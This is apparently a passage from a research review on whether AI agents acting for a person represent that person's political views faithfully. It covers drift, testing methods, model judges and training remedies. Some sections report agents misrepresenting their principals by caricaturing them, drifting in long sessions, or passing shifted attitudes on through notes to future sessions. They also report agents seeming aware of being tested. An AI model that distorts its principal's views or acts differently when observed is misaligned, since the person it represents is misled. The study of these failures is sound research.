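| Study | Other speaker | Length | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Opponents or own side | Several rounds | Agent's rating of the problem | Moved towards default |
| Ko and Geiping | Opponent | 20 turns | Agent's rating of its position | Often moved towards neutral |
| Olejnik | Critic of a post | One reply | Ideology and force of the text | Hardened |
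| Seckin and colleagues | Ally pushing a belief further | 30 turns | Agent's answers about the belief | Hardened |

No study has varied the differences between these designs one at a time, so any explanation is an inference. The most important difference may be the other speaker's goal. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' same-party debates, no agent had instructions to make the others more extreme, and the agents moderated. In Seckin and colleagues' conversations, the partner had that aim. Agreement alone doesn't seem to make an agent's views more extreme, but repeated pushing from an ally can.

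The choice of measure could explain why opponents softened agents in two studies and hardened them in another. An agent can write an angry rebuttal while the position it reports moves towards the centre. Suppose a shareholder's real position is 5.0 on the scale, and an activist's agent accuses her of putting dividends before the planet. Her agent's reply might read like the work of someone at 6.5, but ten messages later the same agent might rate her position as 4.2. It would have caricatured her in the reply and then drifted past her real position in the rating.

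Conversation length probably explains less of the shift, because Taubenfeld and colleagues saw most of the movement in the first round, before concessions had time to build up.

### Long conversations and tool-using agents

Leins and colleagues tested newer models in longer conversations, though with a nonpolitical persona. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD who told a friend about the school day for 28 turns. The persona became less consistent over the conversation, and reminders reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it.

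The researchers used only personas with moderate or strong symptoms, because those with mild symptoms had shown negligible drift in earlier work. If politics works the same way, agents should be least stable when they act for people whose views are far from the model's default. The earlier work also found that models could still answer direct questions in character after their spontaneous behaviour had started to change. An agent might therefore describe the shareholder correctly when she asks about her file, but argue less and less like her in a debate.

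In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of agents using tools, mostly for programming, the longest of which ran to thousands of steps. They copied each session at several points and put unrelated questions to the copies, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, so that the questions couldn't affect the work. In a new chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python and explain why. They scored how closely answers kept to the usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3. In one representative session, the scores of 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.30 points from the same models' scores after meaningless text of equal length.

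The change appeared early and did not build up over the session. It also persisted after compaction, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03 points. The sizes are uncertain because scores from different judging models differed even on whether the average effect across all sessions was positive or negative. But the scores agreed on which of the compared models changed most. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

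Ding and colleagues measured manner and expressed preferences, not politics. They found that the default manner itself changed, which complicates the idea that agents drift back to a default. A model's politics may be steadier. *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports that eight models' political leanings shifted by no more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale over four stages of role-play.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by contrast, models were generally stable in coding conversations and drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy. That study measured activity inside three older open-weight models instead of scoring their answers, which may explain the disagreement. Neither it nor ContextEcho tested an agent representing someone's politics, so we don't know how stable such an agent would be over thousands of steps.

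### Working conditions and notes to future sessions

An agent's expressed politics can also shift when nobody has mentioned politics. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), a post in the newsletter Free Systems, describes an experiment with 3,680 sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent played "Worker C" on a four-person team and summarised a technical document under strict rules. For half the agents, the manager quickly accepted the work and gave clear feedback. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's politeness and whether poor performers might be shut down and replaced. The agents then answered a survey of political attitudes on a 7-point scale.

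Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay, politeness and threats made no big difference. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became noticeably more favourable to redistribution and trade unions.

The shifts were small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points. The researchers emphasise a standardised measure, Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. It reached −0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a medium to large effect. A small shift can produce a d of that size if a model gives nearly the same answers in every session. The size of the shift in points matters more to a principal. A shift of 0.3 points would change the shareholder's vote only if she was already close to the dividing line.

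None of these agents represented a person, and a detailed file on one might have kept their answers steadier. If the same shift occurred in agents that do represent people, it would make a conservative seem more moderate and a liberal more radical. The researchers measured what agents said about politics, not how they acted on anyone's behalf. They also saw signs that some agents knew they were in an experiment.

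In a smaller follow-up, which the researchers call preliminary, agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves working in a different setting. New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those given notes from the repetitive work still showed the shift in attitudes. Almost all the notes covered working conditions but few mentioned politics, so a principal who read her agent's notes might see no political opinion to correct.

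## How to test whether an agent represents its principal faithfully

The simplest test is to ask the principal whether her agent represents her well, but people can be satisfied with an agent that gets their views wrong. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped build agents to speak for them on household energy. They corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own, and had the description updated when the answers differed too much. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

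Fell then gave new scenarios to the people and their agents separately. Some agents chose the same side as their person every time, while others almost never did. The agents never chose "neither", gave more strong answers than the people, and resembled one another more than the people did. The participants hadn't seen these results, so they were judging their agents by answers they had already helped to correct. Some had come to prefer the agent's answer to their own. The study was small and the topic wasn't partisan, but a conservative could just as easily read her agent's fluent case against emissions reports and decide she agreed with it.

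A better test records the principal's views before the agent can influence them. The procedure below combines methods from separate studies, and nobody seems to have run all of it.

### Collecting the principal's answers

The tester first decides whose views the agent should match. Gudiño-Rosero notes that researchers can check a model of one citizen against that citizen's stated preferences, whereas a model of a party has to preserve the different views within it. The shareholder's agent should match the shareholder, but a survey of other conservatives is still useful because it shows whether an error shifts the agent's portrayal of her towards the typical conservative or past that point.

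The tester also needs to decide whether the agent is a delegate or a trustee. Most evaluations treat models as delegates, as Fulay and colleagues point out, and score them against what people say they want. Testing a trustee requires other evidence, such as whether the shareholder accepts a vote after reading the arguments on both sides.

Before anyone builds the agent, the principal votes on a set of proposals, says how strongly she feels about each, and explains a few of her votes in her own words. The developer keeps these answers out of the agent's file. If she is conservative, the set should include some proposals on which she disagrees with most conservatives, since an agent that votes as most conservatives would will do well on the rest. Fu and colleagues found two models that followed a user's conservative label even when the user had stated a left-leaning opinion.

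These disagreements are hard to identify because people sometimes give answers that don't reflect their views. Suppose the shareholder answers 100 yes-or-no questions. She agrees with her party on 80 of them, but on each question she has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving the opposite of her real view. On average, she will appear to disagree with her party on 26 questions, of which 18 are real disagreements and 8 are mistakes. An agent that knew her real views perfectly would match only 18 of those 26 answers, or 69%.

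*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in software engineering, where researchers compare model judges with people on the items that people dispute most. Choosing items because the human raters disagreed makes those raters look unreliable, so a model can seem better than a person when it isn't. One of their remedies is to choose the items with one group of raters and score the judges against another. With a single principal, the tester can ask that person the questions twice, use the first answers to find the disagreements, and score the agent against the second. The perfect agent would then match about 90% of the 26 answers, and an agent that always followed the party line would match about 35%.

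### Recording what the agent does

The tester should record the agent's votes, offers and concessions as well as its words, and ask the agent to state its principal's position at several points during a long task. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on behalf of invented people, concludes that reaching an agreement doesn't show that an agent has represented its principal faithfully.

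For a divided budget, Anthis and colleagues used a simple measure of how close the outcome was to what a person wanted:

overlap = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points)

If the shareholder wants to split a budget 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/35/25/15, the differences add up to 30 percentage points and the overlap is 85%. But the group might have settled on a similar budget without her agent, since other people's agents may have argued for much the same split. The tester should therefore rerun the negotiation with an agent that has no information about the shareholder, and measure how much her own agent adds to the overlap.

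### Blind ratings

The principal and a group of adherents then rate a shuffled set of statements without knowing who wrote them. The set contains statements by the agent, earlier ones by the principal, some by other adherents, and some by an agent that received only a party label. Raters say whether they would endorse each statement, whether it is too extreme or too mild, and whether they think a real adherent wrote it. The principal may recognise her own writing, so it would help to leave a few weeks between writing and rating.

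The test would also benefit from including statements from an agent built for a different conservative. Fell suspects that some participants showed the Barnum effect, in which people accept a general description as a personal one. If the shareholder rates the other conservative's agent as highly as her own, her rating is poor evidence that her agent reflects her own views in particular.

Political opponents can't stand in for adherents when rating how faithfully an agent represents the adherents' views. A survey of 1,056 American partisans, reanalysed in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), found that Democrats and Republicans each thought the other side was roughly twice as negative towards them as it really was. Raters with this misperception might well accept a caricature of the other party.

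A study of perceived slant by Andrew Hall of Stanford, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer shows that blind comparison can work on a large scale. They put 30 political questions, on topics like school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. Then 10,007 Americans compared the anonymised answers head to head, making 180,126 judgements in total, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger.

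These results don't measure caricature, because the models weren't speaking for anyone. Perceived slant can also differ from real slant, and Hall accepts that people may not see a factually correct answer as neutral. The same design would work for agents, however. Conservatives could judge whether an agent's statement or a real conservative's is more extreme, which is easier than placing each on a scale. They would also need to say whether they endorse either statement, since the less extreme one may still be a caricature.

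### What each score can miss

| Score | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | Flattening | Agents for ten conservatives all answer 5.4, although the conservatives range from 3.5 to 6.8 |
| Agreement on votes | Intensity | The agent votes no, as the principal would, but calls a proposal she mildly dislikes an attack on American industry |
| Passing as genuine | Shared stereotypes | Conservatives believe that a conservative wrote the statement, but few would sign it |
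| The principal's satisfaction | Influence on the principal | She adopts the agent's view after reading it |
| The final deal | Other agents' influence | The group would have chosen the same budget without her agent |

The exaggeration coefficient and the ideological consistency score can both reveal exaggeration, but a good result on either doesn't show that the agent represents the individual accurately. Wang and colleagues report a framing experiment, which tests whether the wording of a choice changes people's answers. The wording had a standardised effect of 0.76 on people and 0.94 on their digital twins, so the twins reproduced the group's behaviour fairly well. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins gave practically no information about who would answer differently from the rest.

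### Can models do the judging?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many studies use models as judges. How closely these models agree with people varies a lot. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three people and three models rate the politics of 200 answers. The median human rating and the median model rating correlated at 0.85, while the ratings from pairs of people correlated at 0.77 on average.

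The models' higher correlation doesn't show that they did better than people, because taking the median of three ratings removes some of the noise in each. By a standard formula for averaged ratings, a second panel of three people should correlate with the first at about 3 × 0.77 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 0.91, which is a little above the models' 0.85. He et al. make the comparison fair by holding out each human rater in turn and scoring that person against the pooled ratings of the others. On their three software-engineering benchmarks, the best model judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

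Fu and colleagues found weaker agreement in August 2026. Three volunteers from their own research lab rated the political stance of 100 responses, and their average ratings correlated at 0.626 with those of three model judges, meaning the two sets of scores shared about 39% of their variation. The researchers deliberately chose the condition in which the model judges agreed with one another least, so 0.626 probably understates how closely the models usually match human ratings. They don't report how well the volunteers agreed with each other, so it's hard to say how much better a human judge would have done. The volunteers were not chosen as members of the American political groups in the study, so their ratings can't establish whether those groups would accept the responses.

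Models do worse when they have to judge whether a text represents a particular person. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary of other people's views on several qualities, including how well it represented their own opinion. No general-purpose model's ratings correlated with theirs above 0.4. A small model trained on 3,600 of the human assessments reached about 0.48. The general-purpose models tested are now old, but a test of faithfulness needs this kind of judgement.

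Using several models as judges doesn't solve the problem, because they may make the same mistakes. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models agreed with each other about persuasion much more than they agreed with people. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) had models label musical tastes as left-wing or right-wing, and cautions that agreement among the models shows a shared association in training data, not that people would agree. A model judge might therefore accept an agent's stereotype of conservatives because the judge has learned the same one.

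Model judges can also label text as partisan when people would not. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared how experts and models labelled 9,830 news articles as left, centre or right. How favourably an article treated a partisan subject, such as Donald Trump, affected the labels from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B two to three times as much as it affected the experts' labels. Further training on the experts' labels brought GPT-4o mini closer to them. A judge this sensitive to tone could mistake an ordinary conservative statement for a caricature.

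If a tester uses a model judge, it makes sense to check it against human ratings separately on each issue. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two model judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.923 across 16,076 answers, but at only 0.400 on gun control.

### Why perfect agreement is the wrong target

Suppose the shareholder gives her settled answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If she answers a set of questions twice, her answers will match on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agent that always gives her settled answer will match 90% of either set. No agent can reliably do better without predicting her slips, so a test that requires a 100% match would wrongly fail a faithful agent.

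Researchers often deal with this by dividing an agent's accuracy by people's own consistency. Wang and colleagues cite interview-based agents that scored 86% on this measure, and twins that scored 87.7% with an unadjusted accuracy of 71.7%. The twins' figures imply that people scored only about 82% against their own earlier answers. The adjustment is helpful, but scores can exceed 100%. In the shareholder's case, the perfect agent would score 90 / 82, or about 110%, because its answers contain no slips while hers do.

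Two different answers can also mean that someone has changed her mind. For this reason, Anthis and colleagues recorded people's preferred budgets before and after each discussion, and a tester could compare the agent's answer with both. If it matches only the later one, the agent may have predicted her new view or persuaded her of it.

### Can digital twins replace some of the raters?

Twins are useful in place of human raters only if they can predict how individual people differ. Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 behavioural experiments, using twins built from more than 500 answers per person. They combined the twins' predictions with a smaller number of human answers, which they used to correct the predictions' average error. At best, the predictions reduce the variance of an estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people and their twins within each experimental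 condition. To replace 10% of the human participants, ρ² must exceed 0.1, so ρ must be at least 0.32. The highest ρ in the 12 experiments was 0.26, and the median was 0.03. The twins couldn't make up for even a 10% shortfall in participants in any of the experiments at their actual sizes.

Those twins ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and many of the experiments had little to do with the information in their profiles. The survey of partisans was a fairer test, because party identity bears directly on the answers. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.22. In each of three model families, the newer model reproduced the differences between the parties more accurately, but the newer Qwen model was slightly worse than its predecessor at predicting individuals. Twins may still help a tester try out questions cheaply, but the final ratings need to come from people.

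### How many ratings a test needs

Suppose that adherents rate their endorsement of statements from 1 to 7, and the tester wants to detect a difference of 0.3 points between the agent's statements and those of real adherents. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the number needed for each kind of statement is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.3)² = 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The test therefore needs about 392 independent ratings per condition, or 784 in total. Smaller differences need many more. Impostors in the Brexit part of Brand and colleagues' experiment scored about a quarter of a point below genuine writers, and detecting that gap with the same standard deviation would take about 565 ratings per condition.

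Ratings from the same person aren't independent, because some people are generous with every statement and others are harsh. If each person gives m ratings and any two of them correlate at r, then:

effective number of ratings = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If each person gives ten ratings, and ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, then 392 ratings contain as much information as about 106 independent ones. To match 392 independent ratings, the tester would need about 1,450 ratings from 145 people for each condition. Having everyone rate both kinds of statement reduces the problem, because a generous rater then raises both averages. The study of perceived slant collected 180,126 judgements, or 18 per person, so they too contain less information than the same number from separate people would.

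The statements need to vary as well. If hundreds of conservatives rate a single statement, the tester learns a lot about that statement but little about the agent. Statements from one agent, or from agents in the same discussion, also tend to resemble each other. In their simulations, Anthis and colleagues used a regression that accounts for which agents shared a discussion or represented the same invented person.

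A single principal can answer only so many questions, and a large panel of adherents can't make up for that. If the shareholder's agent matches 8 of her 10 votes, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). With 32 matches out of 40, the range is still 64% to 91%.

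## Prompting and training for faithful representation

A developer whose agent exaggerates the politics of the person it acts for can rewrite the agent's instructions or train the model further. Most tests of these remedies use simulated voters or parties, and researchers rarely ask the people represented whether the result is better.

### Warning the model about stereotypes

People who learn that they are relying on a mental shortcut can often correct for it. Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts based on this idea. The first began with a warning about the representativeness heuristic and its link to stereotypes. The second asked the model to give reasons for its answer. The third showed the model its first answer and the description of the heuristic, then asked for a revision.

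They scored the results with a measure of stereotyping called kappa:

κ = R* / P(a* | group)

Here a* is the answer that most distinguishes the group from the other party in the model's portrayal. R* is how many times as often the model gives that answer for the group as for the other party, and P(a* | group) is the share of the group's real members who chose it. Suppose a model answers 7 in 60% of its attempts to place Republicans and 5% of its attempts to place Democrats, but only 15% of real Republicans choose 7. Then R* is 12, and κ is 12 / 0.15, or 80. A high κ means the model relies heavily on an answer that is distinctive but uncommon.

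| Model | κ, no remedy | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

In the election survey, all three prompts sharply reduced κ in the four models that started highest, but they barely changed it in Qwen2.5, and the warning raised it in Llama 3 8B. Real respondents' answers to the survey give a κ of 17.8, so Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B were already below the human level. By that standard, the warning brought Llama 3 8B closer to real people, although Jeoung and colleagues treat a higher κ as worse.

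A model can have a lower κ without placing the parties more accurately. A model that gave identical answers for both parties would have an R* of 1 and, in the example above, a κ of only 6.7. Qwen2.5 also exaggerated the gap between the parties nearly as much as GPT-4 did, with an average γ of 0.76 compared with 0.89, although its κ was a tenth of GPT-4's.

A warning about stereotypes also gives an agent no information about its principal. It could increase the error in a model that already portrays conservatives as more moderate than they are, as GPT-5.4 mini did on vaccine safety.

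### Giving a persona its own exceptions

A developer could instead tell the model that real people hold mixed views. In November 2026, Bang and colleagues tested this instruction and other common remedies, such as invented life stories and more random sampling. With Qwen3.8-27B, these weakened the links between a persona's opinions mainly by making its answers less stable. Real people who took one survey twice, ten days apart, crossed the midpoint of the scale on 8.1% of questions, while the personas did so on 14.9% to 18.1%. An agent that behaved this way might vote differently on the same emissions report from one day to the next.

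Bang and colleagues' own method gives each persona stable exceptions to its party's line. They start with a person's demographic details, party and ideology, and then add three randomly drawn predispositions:

- how closely the person follows politics;
- how important they find each of six values, such as tradition and security;
- where their views differ from those of people with similar politics.

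Personas that follow politics closely get no exceptions, while those that rarely follow it get them on about four issues in five. This reflects an old finding in political science that people who pay attention to politics are the most likely to have consistent ideologies. For example, one persona, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate change and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

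The researchers then make the persona's answers more consistent by raising each answer's probability to a power and rescaling. With the power they use, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes about 94–6. Finally, they shift the answers so each party's totals match those of a separate group of real people who took the same survey.

Bang and colleagues measured error by comparing the correlations among simulated answers with those among real ones. With Qwen3.8-27B on the policy survey, the error was 1.65 for their method and 2.15 for the best alternative, when both were 90% as consistent as real people. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10, so the method removed roughly half of the alternative's avoidable error. It also had the lowest error with the other open model and on the other two surveys. Replacing the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error to 2.10,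 so longer prompts don't explain the gain.

The method worked less well on GPT-6.1 Sol. With answers matched to each party's totals, the method's error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for a simple instruction to hold mixed views. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each exception to every question in a policy area, so a persona described as more conservative on climate became more conservative on all the climate questions. The personas also overreacted to how news stories framed an issue. Qwen's personas shifted about four to five times as much as real people, down from more than six times with the ordinary personas.

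These personas resemble a population better than standard ones do, but their random exceptions don't belong to any particular person. An agent acting for someone would need that person's real exceptions. The shareholder's file could include a statement that she is noticeably more liberal on emissions reports than most people who share her politics. Interviews like those the Stanford students devised could supply such statements. Exceptions didn't carry over to issues that the prompt left out, so the file would have to cover each issue separately.

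### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more likely. For each example, the training reduces this loss:

loss = −Σ log π(next token | prompt and answer so far)

A token is a word or part of a word, and π is the probability the model gives it. The next token of an example adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. The method uses no examples of bad answers.

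Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Developers keep a fixed copy of the model as a reference. They then train the model to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Suppose β is 0.1, and the model is now twice as likely as the reference to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one. The expression in square brackets is then log 4, or 1.39, but the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.63, so further training will keep widening the gap between the two answers.

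DPO's loss contains no term for how partisan the principal is. It depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when both become less likely, for example if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this drop in both probabilities as a known problem. The lost probability goes to other answers, and in political training some of those could be more extreme than the preferred one.

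### Agents trained on party manifestos

Van Mulders and colleagues used both methods to build Digital Pantheon, a simulation of the negotiations after the 2019 election in Flanders. Their agents are versions of Gemma 3 27B trained on the manifestos of three parties: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

Van Mulders and colleagues split each manifesto into short passages and had Gemma write training examples from them. Each example has a citizen's question, a preferred answer that restates the manifesto in the first person, and a rejected answer that takes an opposing ideological position or no position. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers taught each agent to speak as the party instead of describing it. The researchers then used DPO to train the agents away from the rejected answers, because they expected that with supervised training alone,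 the model would keep its usual neutrality under pressure.

On each turn of the negotiation, the software took up to five relevant passages from a party's manifesto and gave them to that party's agent as limits on what it could concede. The agents negotiated each of 22 policy areas for four rounds. Another agent, built on N-VA's model but told to act as a neutral broker, drafted the agreement.

Another model, Qwen3.6 27B, traced each measure in the final agreement back through the agents' opening statements to the manifesto passages. It also checked whether each measure appeared in the agreement the three parties signed in 2019. The table combines three runs, with 2,629 traced measures.

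| Origin of the measure | Share of measures | Fully in the real agreement | Partly in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, kept intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% |
| Manifesto, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% |
| Blend of different manifestos | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% |
| Opening statement only | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% |
| No earlier source | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% |

About 71% of the measures had a source in a manifesto. For example, a guarantee against forced school mergers came word for word from N-VA's manifesto. The agents invented most of the others during the negotiation, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. Some of these may have been in a manifesto too, since the tracing covered only the passages that the search had retrieved. Measures with a manifesto source were more likely to match the real agreement, but over half of all measures had no counterpart in it.

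Tracing of this kind would be useful for delegated agents. If the shareholder's agent offered to trade away her vote on executive pay, she could check whether the offer was based on anything she had said.

Van Mulders and colleagues also scored each party's influence on the agreement, giving more credit for measures that were kept unchanged. N-VA had 40%, CD&V 32% and Open Vld 28%, the same order as their seat counts. N-VA's lead is hard to interpret because its model drafted the agreement and the software gave that model each party's voting power. In early tests, an untrained broker favoured the more moderate parties.

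The results can't show how much the training helped. The researchers haven't yet compared these agents with untrained ones given the same manifesto passages, or had people check Qwen's labels. Gemma may also have seen the real 2019 agreement in its original training data, which would make matching it less impressive.

### What the training pairs reward

Digital Pantheon's training rewards what Van Mulders and colleagues call "combative partisan rhetoric" by rejecting answers that take no position. They have a good reason, since a party has little use for a negotiator that retreats into neutrality. But many people are neutral or unsure about some issues, and an agent trained this way would learn to avoid saying so. The shareholder might say that her view on emissions reports depends on the cost, and Digital Pantheon's method would probably mark that answer as rejected.

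The pairs also include no examples of overstating the party's view. On the 7-point scale for environmental regulation, a preferred answer might correspond to 6.0, the party's platform, and the rejected ones to 4.0 and 2.0. Training on those pairs pushes the model away from the middle and the left, but doesn't teach it that 7.0 is wrong. It would be useful to include overstated versions of the party's view as rejected answers.

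Van Mulders and colleagues measured how much of each party's manifesto survived the negotiation, not whether the agents sounded more extreme than the parties, so we don't know whether these agents were caricatures. A manifesto is also the wrong reference for an agent that represents a voter instead of a party, and retrieving more of it would reinforce the error.

### Beliefs or surface mimicry

A trained agent might only have learned a party's phrases. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tested whether trained models also behaved like members of the US Congress. They used supervised fine-tuning to train three small models, now old, to represent five positions from progressive left to conservative right. The training data consisted of politicians' statements, party manifestos, rankings of political statements, and bills from Congress labelled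 by policy area and subject.

The models then decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills. Politicians who co-sponsor similar bills get similar scores on a common measure of ideology, and Paschalides and colleagues calculated the same score for each model. The table shows how far each model's score was from the average for real politicians with the position it represented, measured in that group's standard deviations. A negative number means the model was too far left, and a positive number means it was too far right.

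| Model | Left-wing, prompt only | Left-wing, trained | Right-wing, prompt only | Right-wing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −1.5 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.7 | +0.7 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −2.3 | −0.8 | +2.4 | −1.2 |

With only a prompt, every model in the table was more extreme than the politicians it represented. Fine-tuning reduced the average error from 2.0 to 1.2 standard deviations, and only half of the models were still too extreme afterward. So here fine-tuning often corrected caricature rather than producing it. The exception was Phi-2, whose right-wing version moved further right than every real politician in that group.

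The trained models had no ideological label in their prompts, so they had learned more than how to respond to one. But their instructions included holding "a strong and unwavering political ideology", and the prompt for each bill gave its sponsor's party. A model could have got a plausible score just by supporting its own side's bills, so this evidence doesn't establish that the models had acquired beliefs.

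Training also made similar positions harder to tell apart. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), Llama 3's progressive and ordinary left-wing versions scored 0.11 and 0.22 before training and 0.26 and 0.28 afterwards. Two people who disagreed about how far and how fast to pursue left-wing change would have had almost the same agent.

Whether training makes a model's answers less varied seems to depend on the training examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models that went through the same three stages of training. One lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning and the other during DPO. The first line's variety fell by 78% on a test of how well models reflect different values. The paper attributes this drop to training on answers from only two other models. Digital Pantheon's examples all came from one model. But *Fine-Tuning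 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether a model starts with too little or too much.

### When training on one issue changes others

Training a model on one political issue can also change its answers on others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* describes this effect in GPT-4.1. The researchers trained it on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that leaned either right or left and never mentioned a party. On subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, the right-leaning version moved right by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the left-leaning version moved left by 0.17. Training on practical business questions produced about three-quarters of that effect. On an established set of opinion-poll questions, the models moved in the same directions but only slightly.

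Some of this looks more like word association than ideology. When asked to choose between left and right as physical directions, the base model chose left 55% of the time, and the version trained on left-leaning economics chose it 64% of the time.

In other cases, training on one subject changes a model's politics with no clear direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour coastal teams. Both copies changed in similar ways, although Terry had expected the Southern one to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. They also sometimes contradicted themselves. One rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, then called marriage equality a basic human right. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned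 to state opinions, or become less coherent.

Spillover could make a delegated agent present its principal's politics as more consistent than they are. Suppose a developer trains a separate agent for each of 1,000 investors, using only their opinions on taxes, and each agent's position on the environment shifts by a fifth as much as its position on taxes. The shift may be small, but nothing else distinguishes the agents on the environment, so their views on taxes would predict their views on the environment perfectly. Among the investors themselves, the two might be only loosely related. The shareholder's low-tax views would make her agent less likely to support the emissions report, whatever she thought of it. This would add to a fault that prompted personas already have. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated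 as real people's.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside four small models. They compared left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each model to find the neurons, or internal units, that differed most. About 4% of neurons differed whatever the topic, and under 1% were specific to one topic. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying the topic-specific neurons mostly affected their own topic.

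Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spillover, but most of it remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average measure of spillover fell from 0.63 to 0.42, a reduction of about a third, while freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%, which appears to be the absolute difference between the two numbers rather than the proportional reduction.

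Mixing in general training data helped unevenly in the GPT-4.1 experiments. With equal amounts of general and economic data, the right-leaning version still shifted clearly on 2 of 10 other topics, and the left-leaning version on all 10. Prompting may be safer for a single principal. With five of the economics examples in its prompt instead of training on all 200, GPT-4.1 shifted almost as much on economics but generally much less on other subjects. But examples in a prompt also have risks, since agents that read X users' old posts produced exaggerated versions of those users.

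### What a better training signal would contain

If the developer still wanted to train the shareholder's agent on the emissions question, the preferred answer should be one she would endorse. The rejected answers should include a stronger version, a milder version and, where she disagrees with it, the standard conservative answer. If she is unsure, the preferred answer should express her uncertainty. Her corrections would be the best source for such pairs. When she changes "I oppose environmental rules" to "I oppose rules that cost more than they save", she provides both a rejected answer and a preferred one.

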